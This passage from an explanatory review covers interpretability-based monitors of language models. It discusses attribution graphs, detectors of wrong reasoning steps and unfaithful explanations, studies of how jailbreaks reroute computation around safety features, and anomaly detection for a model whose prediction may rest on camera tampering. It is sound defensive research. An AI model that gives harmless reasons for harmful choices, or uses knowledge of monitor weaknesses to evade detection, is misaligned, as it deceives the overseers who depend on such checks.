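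*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds attribution graphs from such features. The method uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This makes the graphs simpler, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. The paper's largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

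### Building and pruning a graph

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model continues with "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph for this prediction has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. The strength of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the input of $t$ for each unit of that activation. This weight covers the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Routes through other features appear in the graph as chains of edges.

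Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. In one, features for "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general. In the other, features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". In an example with made-up numbers, the general sports feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6 on both words, and the basketball feature has an activation of 2.0 and weights of 0.9 on "basketball" and −0.4 on "football". The edges into "basketball" are 0.9 and 1.8, for a total of 2.7, and the edges into "football" are 0.9 and −0.8, for a total of 0.1.

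Edges can be added in this way only if the computation is linear. Transcoders bypass the nonlinear part of the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues remove the remaining nonlinearities by fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add error nodes for the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate. With these corrections, the substitute reproduces the model's activations and output exactly on that one prompt.

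The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, directly or through other features. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand to make it easier to read.

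### Limits of attribution graphs

Without the error nodes and fixed attention, the substitute is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of these prompts. Small errors in early layers can grow in later ones. Error nodes correct the output but have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show where their contribution comes from.

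A substitute can also reproduce the model's output without working the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the right size. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. Across prompts, the effects generally, but not always, matched the graphs.

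Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved between tokens, but also leaves out why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" after the opening "N". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects where the heads attend. For the same reason, such a graph would miss a central link in the GPT-2 circuit from the introduction, where S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers.

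In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A monitor can still use graphs that people find hard to understand if some measurable properties of the graphs differ between good and bad cases.

### How CRV scores a reasoning step

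Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied this idea to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in four steps:

1. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps at most the 128 most active ones for each token.
2. For each reasoning step, CRV builds an attribution graph at the step's last token. It traces influence back from up to ten likely next tokens and includes at most 4,096 features.
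3. CRV prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then computes a fixed list of measurements.
4. A classifier made of gradient-boosted trees, like those in ProxySPEX, converts the measurements into a score for how likely the step is to be wrong.

The measurements belong to three families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the most likely next token, entropy of the next-token probabilities |
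| Node | Average and highest activation, average influence on the output, influence of the error nodes, number of active features in each layer |
| Topology | Number and strength of edges, share of possible edges that exist, how strongly the graph depends on hubs, shortest path from the prompt to the output |

The classifier's only input is these summaries. They do not include what any feature means, so the classifier cannot check, for example, whether an addition feature was active during an addition.

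Llama generated the data by evaluating random Boolean and arithmetic expressions and solving word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a program also checked the steps, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those on which the program and the larger model agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because later steps can be correct in themselves but start from a wrong number.

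### CRV compared with simpler detectors

The table gives the AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance.

| Task | Steps | Wrong | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 52.91 | 53.63 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 54.22 | 54.41 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 55.86 | 56.02 |

The best baseline on Boolean logic was the probability of the most likely next token. On the other two tasks, it was energy, a score based on the overall size of the logits. CRV beat these baselines, neither of which requires training, by 8 to 17 points. The choice of classifier in CRV matters little, since a logistic regression on the same measurements scored 76.4, 89.5 and 73.8 on the three tasks.

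The activation probes performed little better than chance. Their input was the average hidden state over a step, taken from the layer that did best on a small validation set. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, this was layer 0, the token embeddings. Each embedding contains no information about the other tokens, so the average reflects which tokens are in the step but not their order. For example, "9 − 5 = 4" and "5 − 4 = 9" would have the same average.

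The training data also contain few wrong steps. With 80% of the data used for training, a linear probe had about 200 wrong Boolean steps from which to learn 4,096 weights. CRV's classifier had the same examples but only a few dozen inputs. Zhao and colleagues based their search for good settings on the MLP probe described in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). That probe's training gives extra weight to the rarer class, but Zhao and colleagues do not mention doing this for theirs.

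Other work has found much stronger signals in hidden states. Linear probes in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had an AUROC of 79 at the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text, and the result held across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These probes predict whether a whole solution will go wrong, which may be easier than checking individual steps because difficult problems fail more often. Even so, CRV's advantage over the probes in its own tests is weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-built probe.

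The timing of the graph matters too. A model's output at any token is a prediction of the next one, so a graph built at the end of "7 × 14 = 98" traces what the model is about to write after the step. The computation that produced 98 appears only to the extent that it affects that prediction. Zhao and colleagues also built the graph just before the model wrote the step, which could allow a warning before the error. The AUROC fell to 68.66 on Boolean logic and 85.95 on arithmetic but hardly changed on GSM8K (70.32).

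### Thousands of false alarms for a few errors

At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, CRV flags 79.17% of correct Boolean steps, 37.09% of correct arithmetic steps and 79.61% of correct GSM8K steps. For 10,000 steps with the error rates in the dataset, this gives:

| Task | Wrong steps | Caught | False alarms | Alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | 417 |
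| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,664 | 33 |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 13 |

On Boolean logic, flagging the same number of steps at random would catch about 16 of the 20 errors. The false-alarm rate for this task, meaning the share of correct steps flagged, is also uncertain because the test set contains only about 50 wrong steps, and the two or three with the lowest scores determine the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data, the rate fell from 79.17% to 66.82%, while the AUROC rose by only 0.17 points.

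The real error rate is probably higher than 0.2%. Llama's final answer was wrong for 7% to 22% of Boolean expressions with five, seven or ten operators. With 10,000 expressions of each length, that is about 3,900 wrong answers. Each should have at least one wrong step behind it, but the dataset has only about 250 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the steps on which both labelling methods agreed probably removed wrong steps more often than correct ones. The remaining errors may be unusually clear, which could make them easier to detect.

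GSM8K has no such filter, so its labels depend on the judge model alone. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, people agreed with the judge 84.1% of the time and with one another 87.3% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps that came after an initial error, and the final dataset leaves those steps out.

### How much of the gain comes from links

Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier without each family of measurements in turn.

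| Measurements | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without topology | 90.89 | 39.19% |
| Without global measurements | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node measurements | 88.31 | 49.07% |

The topology measurements describe the pattern of links most directly but contribute the least. CRV beats the energy score by 16.0 points in its full version and by 14.4 points without the topology measurements.

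Links may contribute more than 1.6 points. The influence scores in the node family include effects along paths through the graph, so some information about links remains after topology is removed. The families also overlap, so removing them one at a time can understate each one's importance, as with backup heads.

Other measurements do not depend on links. The global family includes the next-token probability and entropy, which any text-based monitor can compute if it has access to the model's output probabilities. Alone, they scored 61.87 and 60.03 on arithmetic, but they may add more when combined with other measurements. The average activation and the total number of active features require transcoders but no graph. A classifier trained only on these kinds of measurements would show how much the links add, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

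Transcoder activations can be informative even without the links between them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a classifier that uses transcoder activations from six layers to distinguish two kinds of failed solution. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it scored higher than the same classifier trained on those layers' hidden states. The transcoder input is 40 to 64 times as wide, which may explain part of the gain, and the paper does not compare it with a random encoding of the same width.

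Text length may also contribute to CRV's accuracy. The total number of active features is one of the measurements that differ most between correct and wrong steps on GSM8K. This total grows with every token in the problem and the solution so far, since each token can have up to 128 active features per layer. Longer expressions lead to more wrong answers, so length alone could help a classifier. However, CRV still outperformed the other methods among arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators, so length probably does not explain the whole gain. A baseline that uses only text length and step position would show how much of the gain they explain.

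### Transfer between tasks

Zhao and colleagues also tested each classifier on tasks it was not trained on. The language model and transcoders stayed the same.

| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 |
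| GSM8K | 62.55 | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean logic, beat the best untrained baseline. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, even though GSM8K problems involve arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 50, which means the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns in the graphs.

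A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 70.62 on GSM8K, slightly more than one trained on GSM8K alone. This shows that one classifier can learn several patterns, but it is not evidence of transfer, because the training data included all three tasks. On Boolean logic, the combined classifier lost more than ten points.

### Correcting a calculation by changing one feature

In the most direct test of the method, Zhao and colleagues used CRV to repair a wrong step. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the classifier's feature importances pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced the activation to one feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set the feature to zero. Llama then wrote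 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

A second case required the opposite change. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), Llama correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature just before this step led the model to multiply 41 by −1, which gives the correct answer, −41.

Zhao and colleagues present these cases as a proof of concept. They do not report how often such repairs succeed or what happens when they change other features. In the first case, the feature is in the last layer, where almost no computation remains, so setting it to zero is close to preventing the model from writing about multiplication at that moment. The repair shows that the feature contributed to the mistake, but not that the shape of the graph did, since the researchers changed a single activation and none of the links.

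A signal that detects errors may also be useless for fixing them. When *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* replaced the hidden states of wrong solutions with those of correct ones, the text became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. This does not conflict with the result from adjusting one feature, because replacing whole hidden states is a much cruder change.

### Code and unfaithful reasoning

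*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to computer code written by Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. CRV's first author co-led the work, so it is not an independent replication. The classifier examines each line of code separately, and GPT-4o provided the labels. The AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java, while the best baselines scored between 51 and 59. None of these baselines was a trained probe.

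The classifiers did not transfer well between programming languages, scoring 53 to 62 when trained on one and tested on another. Performance on Python rose from about 80 for 10-line programs to nearly 92 for 30-line programs. He and colleagues attribute this to the richer activations in longer programs, but the classifier may again be using length itself.

All of these tests use ordinary chat models. Zhao and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which search, backtrack and correct themselves at length. One attribution graph in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows why such models are harder to monitor from their text. After proposing 70 as an answer, a reasoning model wrote "Wait", as if it had noticed a problem. The prediction of that word depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. Neither the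 proposed answer nor any feature for checking it contributed noticeably. This is a single example, and a graph with fixed attention weights could miss a check that works by changing where the model attends.

A written explanation is unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Unfaithfulness is closer to a safety problem than wrong arithmetic is, because a model could give harmless reasons for a harmful choice. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether CRV could detect unfaithful explanations, using the same Llama model and CRV's published transcoders. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, on a GPU with 80 GB. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CRV was 68.0% accurate, compared with 61.1% for a language model that judged the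 text. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, CRV was 63.0% accurate and the judge 73.7%.

Shen and colleagues then built their own detector, CIE-Scorer, which reduces the size of the graphs. In each sentence of the reasoning, it looks for tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It traces only those tokens and uses a graph neural network to convert each sentence's graph into a vector. It also computes a vector for each sentence from the hidden states at layer 15. It treats a large mismatch between the two sequences of vectors as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

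CIE-Scorer ran on all four datasets and was 78.0% accurate on TruthfulQA and 77.0% accurate on AQuA. The gain over CRV is encouraging, but the comparison did not include a probe trained on the hidden states, which CIE-Scorer uses. The paper gives two F1 scores for AQuA, 72.8 and 79.7. People assigned the labels based on visible signs in the reasoning, so even a perfect score would not prove that the detector had identified the model's actual reasons.

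### Adding attention links to activation probes

Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, trained detectors of wrong reasoning steps on hidden states, then added measurements of links and checked whether the detectors improved. The work on CRV lacks this comparison. The links are attention weights, which are much easier to compute than influences between features.

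For an edge with attention weight $a_e$, let $w_e = -\log a_e$, so that a weaker connection has a larger $w_e$. The curvature of the edge from token $v_1$ to token $v_2$ is

$$F = 2 - \sqrt{w_e}\left(\sum_{e' \text{ into } v_1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}} + \sum_{e' \text{ out of } v_2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}}\right)$$

Suppose one edge leads into $v_1$ and one leads out of $v_2$, each with an attention weight of 0.6. If the edge from $v_1$ to $v_2$ also has a weight of 0.6, its curvature is 0. If its weight is 0.05, its curvature is −2.8. A low value can mark a weak connection between two strong ones, which may be a bottleneck for information. It can also mean that the two tokens have many other connections.

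The test used solutions by seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Experts had marked the first wrong step in each wrong solution. Kim and colleagues scored each detector by the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which it flagged nothing and the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flagged was the first wrong one. The last column of the table is for detectors that use simpler summaries of attention instead of curvature, such as how widely each token's attention spreads.

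| Detector | Alone | With curvature | With simpler attention measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token of a step | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| MLP probe on the last token of a step | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.302 |
| ReProbe, a small transformer that reads every token of a step | 0.293 | 0.347 | 0.310 |
| Logistic regression on spectral measures like Noël's | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.330 |

Curvature improved all four detectors, but the gain for the MLP probe was too small to distinguish from chance. ReProbe gained the most, perhaps because it receives the curvature at every token and can use changes in curvature over a step. Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation. Computing the curvature added 18% to the language model's forward-pass time. The best score, 0.347, is still low. A detector would get about that score if it left 35% of correct solutions unflagged and found the first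 wrong step in 35% of incorrect ones.

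## Attribution graphs of jailbreaks and retrieval errors

Two studies from 2026 apply attribution graphs to failures that resemble problems in deployed models more closely than arithmetic errors do. One compares the graphs of harmless prompts and attempted jailbreaks. The other compares the graphs of right and wrong answers to questions about supplied documents. Both found that the graphs differed in shape, but shape also depends on simpler factors, such as text length.

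### Comparing harmless prompts with jailbreak attempts

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, paired 30 harmless requests with 30 jailbreak attempts and ran them on Llama 2 7B Chat. Four attempts succeeded. For each prompt, the team built a graph of transcoder features in the model's first six layers. They then matched features between the two graphs of a pair by the similarity of their activations and computed four measures:

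- Graph deviation is the share of features, across both graphs, that have no match.
- Suppression is the number of features whose activation falls by more than half in the attacked prompt.
- Emergence is the number of features that are active only in the attacked prompt.
- Path rerouting is the average relative change in the 20 strongest paths of the harmless prompt's graph.

The strength $A(p)$ of a path is the product of the strengths of its links, and its relative change is

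$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attacked}}(p) - A_{\text{clean}}(p)|}{A_{\text{clean}}(p)}$$

A path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.20. If the second link falls to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, a relative change of 0.75. If that link instead rises to 1.0, the strength rises to 0.50, a relative change of 1.5.

The table shows how each measure correlates with attack success. The last column comes from a second run on the same prompts with the first 16 layers.

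| Measure | Correlation, 6 layers | 95% interval | Correlation, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | −0.119 |
| Suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | −0.180 |
| Emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | −0.111 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.213 |

Only path rerouting has a significant correlation in the first run (p = 0.010). Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around the safety features without switching them off. That would fit with Yin and colleagues' finding that harm features are still active when refusal fails. However, the suppression measure was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs, so a correlation with it would have been hard to detect.

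The rerouting result is fragile. With 16 layers instead of six, the correlation is no longer significant, and the scores of individual pairs are almost uncorrelated between the two runs (−0.06). Wagle and colleagues attribute this to poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5 to 10. But the six-layer analysis also includes layers 3 and 5, where the transcoders explain only 21% and 44% of the variance in what they imitate. If poor transcoders distort the 16-layer result, the six-layer result is also in doubt.

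With only four successes, the correlation also depends heavily on a single label. The attack with the highest rerouting score (1.49) counts as a success even though the model's reply opens like a refusal, because longer versions of the reply went on to include technical content. If it counted as a failure, the correlation would drop to about 0.32 and no longer be statistically significant.

The measure's name is also misleading. The measure compares only paths that exist in both graphs, so a new path does not affect it. A path that only gets weaker can add at most 1 to the average. Three of the four successful attacks scored above 1, so some of their shared paths must have more than doubled in strength or changed sign. The graphs also link features only at the same token position, which leaves out the attention heads that carry information between tokens.

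Wagle and colleagues did not train a detector. Their closest result to one comes from eleven prompts with a similar attack strategy, where the four successful attacks scored 0.88 or more and the seven failed ones scored 0.67 or less. A random ordering would separate them this well once in 330 times. But the team chose the threshold of 0.8 from these same results, and it does not work for the full dataset. The mean and standard deviation for all 30 pairs imply that at least one failed attack outside the group scored above 0.9.

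A rerun on 500 new pairs was inconclusive because the two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics. Their graphs therefore had almost no features in common, and the rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 successful attacks. A deployed monitor would face a similar problem, because incoming prompts do not come paired with a harmless counterpart.

### Lost routes and new routes

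Wagle and colleagues also describe attacks as removing parallel routes while keeping a subset of the harmless prompt's links. This description comes from one illustrated pair of graphs. The graph of a request for a poem has 29 features and 80 links. The graph of the attacked version has 14 features and 19 links, and all 19 links are also in the first graph. The model refused the attacked version, so the attack failed.

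In a second failed attack, the number of features fell from 90 to 33, but both graphs have 80 links. The paper interprets the constant number of links as a sign that the remaining routes carry more of the computation, but pruning is a simpler explanation. According to the paper, pruning kept at most 80 links per feature, but three of the four graphs in these examples have exactly 80 in total, as if the limit applied to the whole graph.

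The successful attacks show the opposite pattern. The number of forks, three-feature patterns where a route splits, rose by 67.5 on average, but one attack added four and another added more than a hundred (the paper gives both 112 and 123). Wagle and colleagues interpret the forks as parallel routes that bypass safety checks. At most, the examples suggest that graphs become simpler when the model refuses and more complex when it complies. That could be true of any refusal, with or without a jailbreak. Graphs of plain harmful requests that the model refuses would help show whether the pattern is specific to jailbreaks.

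The team tested whether new features cause the jailbreaks by zeroing the three most active ones in each successful attack. None of the four interventions restored refusal. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activation, so the rest may have been enough to keep the attack working. The paper's abstract claims that targeted interventions improve robustness, but every intervention failed. It also mentions experiments on several models, although the attack experiments cover only one.

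*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, removed links instead of features. It used 100 successful jailbreaks to train switches on the model's 1.6 million links between heads, MLP layers and the residual stream, then selected the 5% of links that best reproduced the start of a compliant answer. Removing these links while the model chose its first token raised the refusal rate on 50 test prompts to 80%, compared with 30% when the first token was random. On a second dataset, limited to hacking and theft, the rates were 48% and 28%.

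This is better evidence that links matter, but it does not show that the links are specific to jailbreaks, because Mehrbod and colleagues did not test the intervention on harmless requests. Without the circuit, the model almost always began with the same repeated tokens, and it wrote nonsense if the links stayed off for the whole answer, so the intervention may prevent the model from starting any helpful answer. Despite its title, the paper reports no false-alarm rate.

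### Graph shape in answers about documents

Retrieval-augmented generation can fail even when the right document is in the prompt. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers, and the team kept 500 correct and 500 wrong ones from each dataset.

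The paper often calls the correct answers faithful, but its labels record only whether an answer is correct. A model can ignore the documents and answer correctly from memory, or answer incorrectly by faithfully repeating an error in them.

Guo and colleagues built the graphs by tracing influence between transcoder features and summing it by token. The nodes are therefore tokens, as in attention graphs, but the links represent estimated influence on the answer. Six measures describe the shape of each graph.

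Two small graphs show how they work. Each has one question token, two document tokens and one answer token. In the first, a star, the other three tokens each feed the answer directly. In the second, a diamond, the question feeds both document tokens, which feed the answer.

| Measure | Star | Diamond | Correct answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path, in links | 1 | 2 | longer |
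| Average number of links per node | 1.5 | 2.0 | higher |
| Density (share of possible directed links) | 0.25 | 0.33 | higher |
| Groups of three nodes with no links | 25% | 0% | fewer |
| Groups of three where two nodes feed the third | 75% | 25% | more |
| Highest PageRank | 0.54 | 0.47 | lower |

PageRank, a score from web search, is high for nodes that receive links from other high-scoring nodes, so a high maximum means one node dominates the graph.

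Guo and colleagues found the pattern in the last column on all three datasets and report a similar one for Qwen3 8B. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper and more evenly distributed processing, in which the question guides the use of the documents. The diamond fits this description on five of the six measures. The exception is the group in which two nodes feed a third, which is most common in the star. They define this group as information merging into one node but later interpret it as information spreading from one node to several.

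The six measures are also less independent than they seem. For a graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ links,

$$\text{average links per node} = \frac{2E}{N}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{E}{N(N-1)}$$

so both rise whenever a graph of the same size has more links. Extra links can lengthen the longest path but never shorten it, and they can only reduce the number of unconnected groups. Four of the six differences could therefore have the same cause, which is that more links remain in the graphs of correct answers.

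### The retrieval error detector

Guo and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict whether an answer was correct. The network receives each node's type (question, document, answer or intermediate), number of links and PageRank, and the strength of every link. In each of two layers, a node first combines information from its neighbours, as in CHARM, and then from all nodes, weighted by attention. The network then takes the mean, sum and maximum of the resulting vectors, adds global measures of the graph's shape, and outputs a probability.

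For each dataset, the team used 500 graphs for training and validation and tested on the other 500. The only baseline was to ask Llama whether its own answer was correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The graph detector did better on all three datasets, improving accuracy by an average of 11.53%. It's unclear whether this means percentage points, since the paper elsewhere calls a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% a 9% improvement.

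The baseline is weak because it uses no training data and has no adjustable threshold. A model that nearly always rates its own answers as correct would score about 50% on these balanced test sets, even if it gave "yes" a higher probability for correct answers. The paper doesn't compare the detector with an activation probe or a text-only classifier, and it reports no test on a dataset the detector wasn't trained on.

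Guo and colleagues achieved the rise from 56.5% to 61.6% by intervening on 667 MuSiQue questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages. More influence flowed between the question's tokens in correct answers, especially in the first eight layers, while more flowed directly from the question to answer tokens taken from the documents in wrong answers. They therefore strengthened attention within the question and halved attention to the documents in early layers, then strengthened the connection between question and answer in later layers.

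The gain of 34 correct answers supports the idea that the question had too little influence, but Guo and colleagues used the same 667 questions for the analysis and the test, and did not compare the intervention with other ways of rescaling attention. They also do not report whether the intervention changed the six measures, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Controls for length, topic, confidence and pruning

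Length is the easiest confound to overlook. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on answer length often matched or beat sophisticated hallucination detectors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one dataset, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Graphs of longer texts have more nodes, which leaves room for longer paths and tends to lower the highest PageRank, because the PageRank scores of all nodes add up to 1. Guo and colleagues' network can also calculate the number of nodes by dividing the sum of their vectors by the mean.

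One control for length is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the question, documents and answer. Another is to test the detector separately on texts of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did for its own detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.955 to 0.980 in all four length groups, but it fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of texts, which had only 31 examples.

A partial correlation is a quicker check. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured how a confidence score varies with answer length after controlling for correctness. The correlation nearly disappeared on one dataset but remained for two of three models on another. Neither Wagle and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report controlling for length.

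Topic is a bigger problem for the jailbreak study, because the harmless and attacked prompts ask for different things. In the 500-pair rerun, graph deviation was between 0.87 and 0.98 for every pair with unrelated topics, whether the attack succeeded or failed. Early layers may be especially sensitive to topic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.866 when distinguishing two harmless collections of text, but only 0.643 when distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that its jailbreak signal became much weaker when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in topic.

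A proper control needs four prompts: a harmless and a harmful request, each with and without the text that the attack adds. Suppose a graph measure is 10 for the plain harmless request, 16 for the plain harmful one, 13 for the harmless one with the added text and 25 for the full attack. The harmful topic adds 6 and the attack text adds 3, which leaves a joint effect of 25 − 16 − 13 + 10 = 6. Wagle and colleagues report only one comparison of this kind, in which a failed attack had a lower rerouting score than a successful one on the same harmful subject (0.63 versus 1.49).

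The best control for the retrieval study would be to sample several answers to each question and compare the correct ones with the wrong ones. The question and documents would be identical, so neither topic nor prompt length could explain a difference. Guo and colleagues did not make this comparison; they generated answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Confidence can change a graph because the graph traces influence back from the model's prediction. If a method starts from several likely tokens, as CRV does, the graph has more starting points when the model is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV's own confidence measurements as simple but informative baselines. Researchers could test whether a graph's shape adds information beyond confidence by training one classifier on confidence alone and another on both, then comparing them on the same answers.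 Guo and colleagues showed that the graph outperformed one measure of confidence, the model's self-judgement, but they did not combine the two or test the probability of the answer. Wagle and colleagues did not control for confidence.

Pruning can create differences in graph size even when every graph uses the same threshold. A rule that keeps 80% of the influence retains one link if that link carries 80%, but eight if ten links carry equal shares. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, used the same pruning thresholds throughout and got a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

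*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much the choice of pruning threshold changes the attribution graphs of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It pruned each graph in nine ways and compared the results in pairs. On average, about a third of the links found in either version were in both, as when two 100-link graphs share 50 links. The settings were deliberately different, some strict about nodes and others about links, so small adjustments would probably change the graphs less.

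Parekh's remedy is to keep only the links that remain under every setting. These links carried 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. He also copied the activations of the remaining nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer. This moved the output towards the first prompt's answer 57% as far as copying the nodes from all versions combined, while copying random nodes moved it 20% as far. His prompts were short factual completions, so the method may work less well on long documents or jailbreaks.

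A simpler check for both studies would be to repeat the comparison at several thresholds and see whether the difference keeps its direction and size. Neither paper reports doing this. The check matters most for Guo and colleagues, because a difference in the number of links left after thresholding could explain much of the pattern they attribute to deeper reasoning.

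## Flagging unusual mechanisms without labelled examples of harm

Most of the detectors described so far learn from labelled failures, such as wrong reasoning steps or hallucinated answers. Developers have no examples of some failures, because these are rare or nobody has noticed them yet. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a trusted set, a collection of cases where the model is known to work normally. The detector learns how the model usually produces a kind of output and flags cases where a different internal process produces the same kind of output.

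### The normal reason for an output

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed flagging unusual mechanisms without labelled examples of harm. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. It may predict an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, so the same prediction can have different reasons behind it.

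In his plan, the developer first collects cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and finds an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction that it will appear safe. For each new input, the detector then checks whether the explanation still accounts for the prediction. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs instead, so it can miss an ordinary input that sets off an unusual process and flag a strange input that the model handles in the usual way.

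A trusted set may contain a few bad cases by mistake, so Christiano assumes that rare reasons are bad. Suppose 95% of the trusted predictions that a diamond is safe arise because nobody tries to steal it, 4.5% because a guard stops the thief, and 0.5% for some third reason. If the developer believes that at most 1% of the trusted cases are bad, the third reason could be camera tampering, so the detector flags any prediction that depends on it. It doesn't flag predictions that depend on the guard, because 4.5% is above the 1% limit.

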